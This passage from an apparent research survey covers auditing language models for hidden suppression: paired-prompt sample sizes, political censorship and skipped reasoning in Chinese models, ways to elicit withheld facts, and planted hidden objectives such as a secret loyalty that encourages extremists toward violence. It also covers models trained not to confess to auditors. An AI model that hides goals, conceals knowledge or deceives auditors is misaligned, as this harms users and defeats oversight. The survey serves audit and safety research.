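With an ICC of 0.1, nine repeats would be enough to match 155 independent pairs, but with an ICC of 0.3 or 0.5, no number of repeats would be enough, because the auditor would only learn more precisely how the model treats the same 31 applications.

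Gated steering probably raises the ICC. When the gate depends only on the prompt, as in CAST, it opens on every repeat of that prompt or on none. If a prompt doesn't open the gate, an auditor could repeat it a thousand times without detecting the steering.

Similar applications cause the same problem as repeats. Alseelawi and Aljumaily allow for a design effect of 1.3 where each template produces two pairs with a correlation of 0.3. When they repeat a prompt, they send it three times and count the majority result once. Gao and colleagues drew their 24,024 pairs from 6,007 job advertisements, about four pairs per advertisement, and resampled whole advertisements to estimate the uncertainty.

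Ignoring such clusters can badly distort a result. Kotawala compared two models on a test that covers 14 subjects. The sample size needed to confirm the gap between them was 432 questions under the formula for independent questions, but 13,621 after correcting for clustering, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. The ICC was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect reached 31.5. An auditor who wrote hundreds of applications from only a few kinds of organisation could have the same problem.

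Żatuchin's study of the brands that models recommend shows how different an audit's power can look when it pools prompts. Auditors in this field often send each prompt only five times. Żatuchin simulated one design that pools eight prompts and three models, and another that sends a single prompt to a single model. Each design compares two conditions, such as gifts for men and gifts for women.

| Size of effect | Power with pooled prompts, 5 runs | Power with one prompt, 5 runs | Runs of one prompt for 80% power |
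|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64% | 1–5% | More than 40 |
| Medium | 97% | 5–10% | 30 or more |
| Large | 100% | 15–19% | 15–25 |
| Very large | 100% | 28–32% | 10–15 |

The pooled design uses 24 times as many answers, which explains much of the difference, and Żatuchin treats the pooled figures as an upper bound. Still, an auditor who used them to plan a test of one prompt would miss a large effect more than four times out of five. Even with 25 runs, the auditor would learn only how the model responds to that prompt.

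How much repeats add depends on the prompts. In a set of 250 questions put to three models, 84% of the variance in the number of brands came from differences between combinations of question and model, and 16% from repeats. At an ICC of 0.84, five answers to one question carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. When one model answered five versions of a single question about gifts, only 7% of the variance came from differences between versions. These figures are for single answers, and the ICC of paired differences is probably lower, because the two prompts in a pair share most of what makes them unusual.

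The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs based on synthetic data that had mistakenly replaced the study's own. The corrected version withdraws those numbers and recommends that auditors estimate both kinds of variance in a pilot.

### Experiments that come close to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have planted gated steering or a weight edit against a group and then tested whether a paired audit could find it. The sample sizes above are therefore calculations that nobody has checked against real suppression. Camargo lists as future work a related test of whether a served model differs from a reference copy mainly on particular political topics, regions or demographic groups.

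*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) comes closest. It describes an attack on diffusion language models, which revise a whole answer repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. At each revision, the attacker reads how probable the desired answer is and adjusts the strength of a steering vector accordingly, without changing the weights or the prompt. On two sets of questions about social bias, this shifted answers towards the attacker's chosen group several times as far as the best vector of fixed strength did.

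The attack also left traces that an auditor could find without knowing its target. The steered model gave more invalid answers, and it was less likely to decline to choose when a question was ambiguous. An auditor could monitor both with a fixed set of questions, but would need to know the model's normal rates. The experiment did not cover free-form text, where omission would appear, and the paper leaves tests of defences to future work.

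Researchers have also planted bias by editing weights. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) used ROME, further training and text added to the prompt to insert biased sentences about gender or race, and all three methods worked well. The researchers asked directly about the bias they had planted, for example by asking for the gender of someone who is bad at mathematics, but an auditor would have to guess what to ask.

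An audit is much easier when the auditor knows what to look for. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to ignore any text inside a chosen marker. Eight questions exposed the change to someone who knew the marker, but monitoring the outputs without that knowledge did not.

Other studies detect changes without paired prompts. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* finds that models trained to forget a topic can be recognised from their answers, even to unrelated questions. This suggests that ungated changes may be detectable, but a gate could remove those traces. The benchmark in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) contains 58 variants of a model, made by further training, deleting weights and adding random noise, but none made by steering or targeted edits.

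Steering can also move outputs in an unexpected direction. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) steered recommendation models along a demographic direction to reduce bias. The internal measure improved, but the outputs became less fair. An auditor who saw only the outputs would have recorded the harm but could not have explained it.

The missing experiment would not be expensive. One team could prepare several copies of an open model, some with a gate set to a real community and some without, and a second team could audit them without knowing which had gates. Repeating this with 155, 626 and 3,923 pairs would show how often paired audits are correct, and how many gates they miss because their prompts never open them.

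## Political censorship in DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Outsiders discovered topic suppression in Chinese language models by reading the models' answers, and could then check what they found. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and, as Pan and Xu describe, prohibit content that undermines national unity or social stability, so auditors know roughly which topics to test. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so researchers can run the models without the companies' filters and examine the activations. Most of this suppression seems to come from training and filters rather than from steering or weight edits, but an auditor of a steered model would start with the same tests.

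### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the reasoning as a record of what the answer could have contained. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a "social issue in China". They also asked about 20 baseline topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, without the words "in China".

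Outright blocking was rare. DeepSeek's service returned an error for four topics and an empty reply for eight, which is 1.9% of the total. For the other topics, Qiu and colleagues calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

The score was zero for 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%), meaning the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer did not. An apology that doesn't mention the topic also scores zero, so this group may include many ordinary refusals. Pan and Xu counted apologies as refusals, which may partly explain why they found a refusal rate of about 36% for DeepSeek on their own questions.

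None of the 20 baseline topics scored zero, but this is weak evidence of a difference, because a sample of 20 would contain no zeros about one time in ten even if the true baseline rate of zeros were also 11%. The full range of scores is better evidence. Sensitive topics scored lower than baseline topics (p = 0.001 for specific events and p = 0.029 for general issues).

An answer can mention its topic and still leave out important points. To look for such omissions, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as R1's expected answer. They then listed words in the expected answer that were missing from the real one. For specific events, "fact" was missing 58 times and "transparency" 52 times. For general issues, the real answers used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than the expected ones did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*,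 the Communist Party's newspaper.

These word lists are weaker evidence than the zero scores. The most frequently missing words included "objective", "dimension" and "core", which a model might use while planning a balanced answer. V3 received that plan as its prompt and could have repeated its vocabulary even if R1 had left out nothing important. The reasoning may also be censored. On historical topics, the real and expected answers were very similar, although about a quarter of the topics triggered censorship. Qiu and colleagues suggest that both the reasoning and the answer may have strayed from the question.

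Many services hide their models' reasoning. Cyberey and Evans (2025) note in *Steering the CensorShip* that OpenAI gave users only a summary of its o1 model's reasoning. The table shows how hiding the reasoning would affect each measure.

| Measure | What remains possible without the reasoning | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and empty replies | The same count | Nothing |
| Relevance score | Counting topic words in the answer | Whether the model recognised the topic or misread the question |
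| Similarity to the expected answer | Nothing, because there is no expected answer | Answers that stay on topic but depart from the reasoning |
| Missing words | Comparison with a different model's answer | Which of the omitted points this model had considered |

When a service hides the reasoning, an auditor can use paired prompts as the reference instead.

### The same request about three places

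Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest paired test of Chinese models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition or drafting a statement. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, and only the city names and the word for the government changed. Each setting had 72 requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

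| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The fictional version rules out the possibility that the models react to any named place. In one example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

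Organising a petition is riskier in China than in Canada, so a model might refuse the version about China to protect the user. American models provide a comparison for estimating the effect of this caution. Their refusal rates differed by 22.9 percentage points between the two versions, while those of Chinese models differed by 62.1. If the American gap reflects ordinary caution, about 39 points of the Chinese gap are due to something specific to the Chinese models. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what that is. They counted blocks by the providers' content filters as refusals, so their figures combine the effects of filters with the models' own behaviour.

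Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising other people and 32.6% of requests to express a view or do research alone. The difference persisted when the activity supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). This resembles censorship on Chinese social media, where earlier research found that the authorities tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. The difference was smaller in American models (15.0% against 0.5%).

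### Matched events

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared events instead of places, pairing each of 32 prompts about topics sensitive in China with a Western parallel. For example, Frank matched the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970, and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. These pairs are less closely matched than prompts that differ only in the city named. The two events differ in scale and probably in how much training text covers them, so a worse answer might reflect less knowledge rather than censorship.

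Frank screened 46 models and got usable results from 38. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese topics 74 percentage points more often than the Western ones. Amazon's Nova, an American model, had a gap of 38 points, so a large gap is not by itself evidence of Chinese regulation. Another 29 models had gaps of no more than ten points in either direction. They could still have weaker suppression, because by the formula in the previous section, 32 pairs cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than about 23 points, even if every discordant pair differs in the same direction.

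In an earlier run with eight prompts, the gap was 88 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and −50 for ERNIE. With the larger set, the gaps were 9 and +74. Frank attributes the changes to noise, but the prompts or the scoring probably differed as well, because a result of seven out of eight would be extremely unlikely if Kimi K2's true gap were around nine points. An auditor who expands a small pilot should keep the original prompts and report their results separately.

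### The same question in Chinese and English

Pairing prompts by asking one question in two languages can mislead an audit, because the language can change the answer even when no company intended it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who saw both answers translated into the same language, chose the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to Beijing in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. In a similar test of questions about China, a language model acting as judge chose the answer from the Chinese prompt in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus.

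Waight and colleagues trace this to training data. In a large public collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Answers to Chinese prompts draw more on Chinese text, so they lean towards the government's position. Differences between a Chinese model's answers in different languages could also come from its training data.

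Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affected refusals more than language did. Both Chinese and foreign models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If censorship came only from Chinese-language data, one would expect Chinese models to behave much more like foreign ones in English.

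Language also changes the form of suppression. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from 62 points in English to about 20. This was partly because Chinese models often deflected instead of refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English. These results are based on preliminary labels from two AI reviewers.

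Frank's language comparison is harder to interpret. The Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive prompts in English but refused three of 16 in Chinese, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini had the same refusal rates. Tone also changed along with language, because the Chinese set contained only accusatory and provocative prompts, while the English set also included neutral ones.

On the same Chinese prompts, Alibaba's Qwen models appear to be shifting from refusals to slanted answers. Another language model rated the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

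| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

All four models scored about 1 on the Western parallels. The exact scores are doubtful, because in a related task the automatic judge labelled 43 answers evasive and a human agreed on only 14 of them. However, the judge's tendency to label answers as slanted should affect all four models. Counting only refusals would have made the newest two look uncensored.

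### Chinese models against foreign ones

Comparing models from different countries is the least controlled of these designs, because the models differ in far more than censorship. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations per model. They wrote the questions in June 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, so they did not choose them with its answers in mind. The Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of questions in Chinese, and the American ones at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

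Differences in training data, customers or technical quality could also explain the gap between the two groups. To test this, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people can discuss publicly in China. The gap was much smaller on these questions, so a general difference in quality or caution is unlikely to explain the whole gap on the sensitive ones. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, also refused least, but its developers' academic roots may explain this just as well as the timing does.

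Results of this kind depend heavily on which models are included. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. When they reassigned the country labels at random, they got a result at least that large 24% of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the 18.4-point figure to −0.9. Their test with three places avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself.

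### Directions for refusal and for skipped reasoning

Public weights let researchers look for the mechanism behind these answers. Cyberey and Evans began with refusals in eight ordinary chat models. For each prompt, they sampled the opening words of possible answers and scored each opening 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if it was unclear. The prompt's refusal score is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each opening. They then computed a refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it tended to refuse and on prompts it tended to answer, with the unclear prompts as the zero point.

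To vary the strength of refusal, they changed the activations h at every token:

h′ = h − proj_v h + λv*

This removes the refusal direction v, as in the projections described earlier, and adds back a chosen amount of it. The vector v* is scaled so that λ = 1 should produce full refusal and λ = −1 full compliance. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting λ = −1 cut the average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests from 0.92 to 0.11. Setting λ = 1 raised the probability of refusing harmless requests from 0.01 to 0.93. When λ was close to zero, models refused about half of the harmful requests.

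Cyberey and Evans studied political censorship in three smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models to imitate R1. On politically sensitive prompts, these models often skipped their reasoning altogether, which the researchers call "thought suppression".

| Size of model | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Skipped reasoning without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 25.0% | 59.8% | 35.0% |
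| 7 billion weights | 32.4% | 75.3% | 43.8% |
| 32 billion weights | 43.6% | 74.8% | 33.2% |

On harmful and harmless prompts, the models skipped their reasoning at most about 5% of the time. When they skipped it on a political prompt but still answered, the answer often followed the Chinese government's position. Qiu and colleagues' method would fail on these answers because there is no reasoning to compare them with.

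The refusal rates in the table are probably higher than a neutral set of political questions would produce. Sensitive prompts from one of the two sources were selected because an earlier Qwen model refused them, and the tested models were also built on Qwen. The results may also not apply to the full R1. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rejected another imitation of R1, built on Llama, because it gave far fewer false answers than the original.

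After the marker that opens the reasoning, a model writes one line break if it is about to reason and two if it is about to skip reasoning. Cyberey and Evans subtracted the probability of one line break from the probability of two, and used the difference in place of the refusal score to find a new direction. In the 7-billion-weight model, adding more of this direction made skipping more likely, and reversing it made the model reason.

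Reversing the direction also changed some answers. With λ = −1, the model explained why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject. When asked about Taiwan, it first repeated the government's position, then described the issue as complex at λ = −0.5 and called Taiwan an independent nation at λ = −1.5. The Tiananmen answer suggests that the model could produce information that it normally left out. The Taiwan answers may show only that strong steering can push a model towards an opinion. Both are selected examples, and Cyberey and Evans do not report how often the method recovered accurate facts.

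If the service shows the model's reasoning, an auditor can see when the model skips it, without access to activations. Skipped reasoning is a useful warning sign, but a company could easily remove it by training the model to write harmless reasoning first.

Frank looked for a political direction by comparing activations on sensitive and ordinary prompts. Finding a pattern that separates the two proves little, because with only 48 prompts and thousands of activations, a simple classifier separated them perfectly even after Frank shuffled the labels. Frank then removed the direction to see whether the answers changed. Across three models, accurate answers rose only from 15 of 32 to 17 of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. After the removal, 39% of Qwen3-8B's answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, so removing a direction can destroy knowledge along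 with the censorship.

In Qwen3-8B, a direction based only on Tiananmen prompts removed almost all refusals about Tiananmen, but a direction based on eight topics lowered the refusal rate on a broader set of prompts only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Access to the activations is therefore more useful to an auditor who already knows which topic to examine.

### Getting censored models to tell the truth

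A model may give a false or empty answer because it is hiding the facts or because it never learned them. Casademunt and colleagues used censored models to test ways of telling these two cases apart. Most earlier experiments used models that researchers had trained to keep a secret, and such artificial secrets may be unusually easy to find.

The researchers studied two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The researchers kept the 100 questions that the larger model answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To establish the correct answers, they collected 20 responses to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, split them into separate claims, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model.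 This left more than 1,500 facts. Because the researchers chose questions that often produced false answers, the models' scores do not estimate how often Qwen3 is censored in general.

| Method | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model 16 earlier questions with truthful answers | Black-box | Among the most reliable |
| Having the model continue a plain text instead of a chat | Black-box, with control over the exact input | Among the most reliable |
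| Writing the start of the model's answer | Black-box, with control over the exact input | More true facts, but also more false ones in the smaller model |
| Having the model continue the user's message | Black-box, with control over the exact input | Worse than an ordinary question |
| Training the model to be honest on unrelated subjects | White-box | Among the most reliable, and the best for the smaller model |
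| Steering towards honesty, or removing the refusal direction | White-box | Not among the most reliable |

Black-box methods did about as well as white-box methods on the larger model, while honesty training clearly worked best on the smaller one. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts without help and 73% after honesty training. The training examples did not mention the sensitive topics, so the model must already have contained the additional facts. No method eliminated false answers.

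The best black-box methods also worked on three much larger models, including an updated DeepSeek-R1. Three black-box methods helped, but two of them require control over the exact text the model receives, which many chat services do not give outsiders. The third, which shows the model other questions first, needs only a long prompt. It helped even when those questions had nothing to do with honesty, perhaps because the censorship training had mostly involved short conversations.

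The researchers also tried to detect false answers without correcting them. The simplest method was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A classifier using the model's activations performed about as well as the accuracy question on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

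These methods give a paired audit a second step. If a model omits a fact about the Tolari, the invented community from earlier sections, the auditor can ask again after a series of unrelated questions. If the fact then appears, the model already had the information when it left it out. This does not prove that anyone suppressed the fact on purpose, because models also omit facts for ordinary reasons. The auditor should also repeat the test with the Verani version of the prompt.

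Nobody appears to have tried asking unrelated questions first on a steered model. These questions might keep the steering vector from switching on if its gate depends on an average over the whole prompt. If the vector still switched on, it would act on every token of the answer, and the earlier questions might make little difference.

### Why these topics were easy to find

Auditors of Chinese models had three advantages that an auditor of hidden steering would lack. The first was that they already knew which topics were likely to be censored. Qiu and colleagues took their topics from an archive of censored articles, Pan and Xu drew on known censored events and blocked Wikipedia pages, and Casademunt and colleagues chose 12 subjects already known to be sensitive. None of these audits found a suppressed topic that nobody had suspected.

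The suppression was also very strong. About ten pairs are enough to detect a 62-point gap, whereas a two-point gap could take thousands.

Finally, the researchers could compare the answers with those of foreign models, which included the missing facts about Tiananmen, and published rules made a political motive plausible. Even with these advantages, none of the studies could fully separate the effects of training data, later training and filters. For a small community that few people write about, every model may know little, and there may be no uncensored answer to use as a reference.

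In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether an auditor can detect suppression without knowing the topic. They trained or prompted models to hide what they knew about one of five subjects, such as athletes or wars. A classifier trained on other models and other subjects then read short stories by each model, all unrelated to the hidden subject, and judged whether the model was hiding anything.

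The classifier recognised the trained models more than 95% of the time, apparently because training had made their writing more repetitive and less fluent. It failed on most models that were instructed to conceal. For those with 70 billion parameters or more, it did no better than guessing, even when it had been trained on the same model. Gated steering should be at least as hard to detect this way, because a closed gate leaves the stories unchanged.

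## Test models with a hidden preference the auditor must find

Auditors of Chinese models knew roughly which topics to test. To see how audits perform without that knowledge, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and check whether an auditor can find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it. Three teams found the objective. People cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, so later experiments mostly use automated auditing agents. These are language models that send prompts to another model, generate hypotheses about its behaviour and test them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that generated the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

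Two experiments from 2026 plant favouritism by training rather than by steering or weight editing. With any of these methods, the favouritism is hard to find because the model can look normal until a prompt triggers it. Training, however, leaves clues that are mostly absent with steering. A trained model may admit the preference, repeat fragments of its training examples or answer unrelated questions slightly differently. Gated steering gives the model no examples to repeat and doesn't change its answers while the gate is closed. If auditors cannot find a trained preference, they should expect trouble with hidden steering too, but a method that finds trained preferences may still miss steering.

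### A secret loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour an unnamed politician. A narrow secret loyalty is a hidden objective that favours a particular person or organisation and takes effect only under a private condition. Here, the condition was that the user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician. The models then encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage.

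The researchers used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and 60,237 artificial conversations. In some conversations the model encouraged an extremist who supported the politician. In the others it refused, either because the condition was absent or because the user supported someone else. The training also penalised any change in the model's answers to ordinary chats.

The table shows how often the models encouraged the user in new conversations. In conversations without the condition, the user either held no extreme views or wanted to act against the politician.

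| Model | Condition met, right politician | Condition absent, right politician | Condition met, other politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, trained without refusals | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

Without the refusals (last row), the loyalty spread to other politicians, especially those politically similar to the chosen one. It also appeared in 39% of conversations with extremists who wanted to act against the politician, but in only 5% of conversations with users who held no extreme views. An auditor who tested similar politicians would probably notice this cruder version, but would find almost nothing in the other three models.

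### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors different amounts of information.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor must find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | A hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | The politician, the condition and the behaviour |
| 3 | The same, plus the condition | The politician and the behaviour |
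| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician | The condition and the behaviour |
| 5 | The politician, the condition and the behaviour | Confirmation only |

At each level, they tried five static methods, which use prompts written in advance:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of an answer that admits to a loyalty, for the model to complete
- writing the start of a supposedly private note in which the model plans its answer
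- having the model continue a plain text instead of a chat
- having the model write the user's messages as well as its own

Only the first method works in an ordinary chat window. The researchers sent each method's ten prompts three times, producing 150 answers across all methods for each model at each level. An automatic judge flagged 106 possible detections, and the researchers checked each one by hand and kept 71.

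| Level | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

With 150 answers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The judge's instructions also required an answer to name the politician, the condition and the behaviour, so a vague admission of loyalty did not count, though a real auditor would have followed it up. At level 4 the prompts already named the politician, which made a full admission easier. That alone does not explain the detections, because the untrained models scored zero at every level.

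The auditor made no detections when it knew the condition but not the politician, and a few when it knew the politician but not the condition. The best single result at level 4 was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. If suppression works similarly, an auditor should first list the groups a company might want to suppress, then consider the circumstances.

The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing agent that improvises conversations from short instructions and has another model score them. At levels 1 to 4, trained and untrained models received similar scores. At level 5, people who read the conversations found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of those with trained models, depending on the model's size. But they also found apparently loyal answers in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which will encourage almost anyone if pushed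 hard enough. These rates are imprecise because there were only 20 conversations per model. Even so, an alarming answer is weak evidence of a hidden loyalty unless auditors can compare it with an untrained model's answers.

A smaller share of loyalty examples in the training data made the models even harder to catch. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data in which these examples made up 3% to 12.5% of the total. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations designed to trigger it, but no static method found it more than once in 30 attempts at level 4.

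Inspecting the training data worked better. Another language model rated 100 sampled conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. In the dataset with a 12.5% share of loyalty examples, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were loyalty examples. But an outside auditor rarely sees a company's training data, and steering or a direct weight edit can suppress a topic without adding anything to that data.

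### Swapping in other politicians

Lamerton and Roger then ran a matched test like the one this reference recommends for suppression. They repeated the level 5 static audit on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the correct one. The audit detected loyalty to the correct politician in 18% of 50 answers and to each of the others in 4% to 8%.

No single comparison is convincing, because a difference between nine detections in 50 answers and four in 50 could easily be chance. But the four alternatives together produced only 10 to 14 detections in 200 answers, and a gap that large between their combined rate and nine in 50 would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time. At level 5, Petri also separated the right politician from the others on three of its four scores. At level 4, where the auditor was no longer told the condition, Petri found no meaningful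 difference.

The same model gave a far clearer result in the scripted conversations, where it encouraged 69.5% of extremists who supported the politician it was loyal to and none who supported another. By the formula in the worked example, about nine pairs would be enough to detect that gap, while the gap in the static audit, roughly 18% against 6%, would need about 116. Both cases used the same model with the same loyalty, but differed in how well the prompts reproduced the condition.

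A paired test can therefore confirm a suspicion much more easily than it can find a target. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible politician under every plausible condition, but consider a full search too expensive. Running 20 Petri conversations for each combination of 100 politicians and 20 conditions would take 40,000 conversations. The earlier estimate for screening 100 topics left out conditions, on the assumption that mentioning the topic was enough to trigger the suppression.

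The loyalty in these models may also have been unusually hard to trigger. It appeared reliably in conversations similar to the training data and less reliably when Petri generated its own messages. Real users would often have failed to trigger it too, and a loyalty that influenced more users would probably be easier to find.

### Giving the auditor better tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tools with auditors who did not know what they were looking for. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post that, before any further training, models trained on documents confessed in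 about 51% of answers and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used whatever tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so the rates below measure how often the agent thought of the right behaviour, not how often it would have made a correct accusation.

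| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing the start of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of earlier Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (requires the weights) | 22.3% |

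The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers to the agent. Without this help, the agent rarely used its tools, and in two thirds of runs it never tried continuing plain text.

These rates are probably too optimistic for hidden steering. Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents, which tend to reveal their training when they continue plain text. When these models had the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time with the best tool. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The agent succeeded with them only 22.2% of the time across all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

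One of the behaviours, withholding information from users who might harm animals, resembles suppression. The agent discovered it in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone, so withholding information is not always hard to notice. However, an auditor is more likely to think of asking about hunting or pest control than about a particular small community.

In another behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training examples contained such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. In models with the weaker training against confession, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs after training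 on documents and in 14 of 16 after training on conversations. The agent suspected the behaviour because of the leaked examples and confirmed it with a paired comparison, but a steered model would have no such examples to leak.

Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and many used their questions to follow up on ideas from the summaries. When the agent steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. In one case, the summaries plainly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery.

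The poor result for honesty steering may be due to the particular tool used. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used a different vector and steered only the tokens whose activations looked dishonest. On the models trained on documents, their tool raised the agent's success rate to between 80% and 90%, compared with about 40% for the original. Their tool requires the model's weights, and they did not report results for the harder models trained on conversations.

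### Amplifying the difference from the original model

An auditor with a copy of the original model can try to make a hidden preference stronger instead of searching for prompts that reveal it. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of Llama 3.2 3B that preferred owls or the soft drink Fanta.

The researchers planted the preferences without mentioning animals or drinks in the training text. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, to always name the owl as its favourite animal. They then trained a second copy, without that instruction, to match the teacher's probabilities when continuing number sequences. Small differences in those probabilities were enough to pass on the preference. They stopped training when the second copy often named owls when asked directly but did not bring them up elsewhere.

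To amplify the preference, the auditor trains a small adapter on the original model to imitate the suspect one. The original model's weights stay fixed. The adapter, called a cartridge, is a set of learned vectors that the attention layers treat like 16 extra tokens before the prompt. Training minimises

L = average over prompts x of KL( π_B(· | x) ‖ π_α(· | x) )

where π_B gives the suspect model's probabilities for the next token, π_α gives those of the original model with the cartridge, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers used 5,000 everyday prompts from Alpaca. The auditor needs the suspect model's output probabilities as well as the original model, which makes this a grey-box method.

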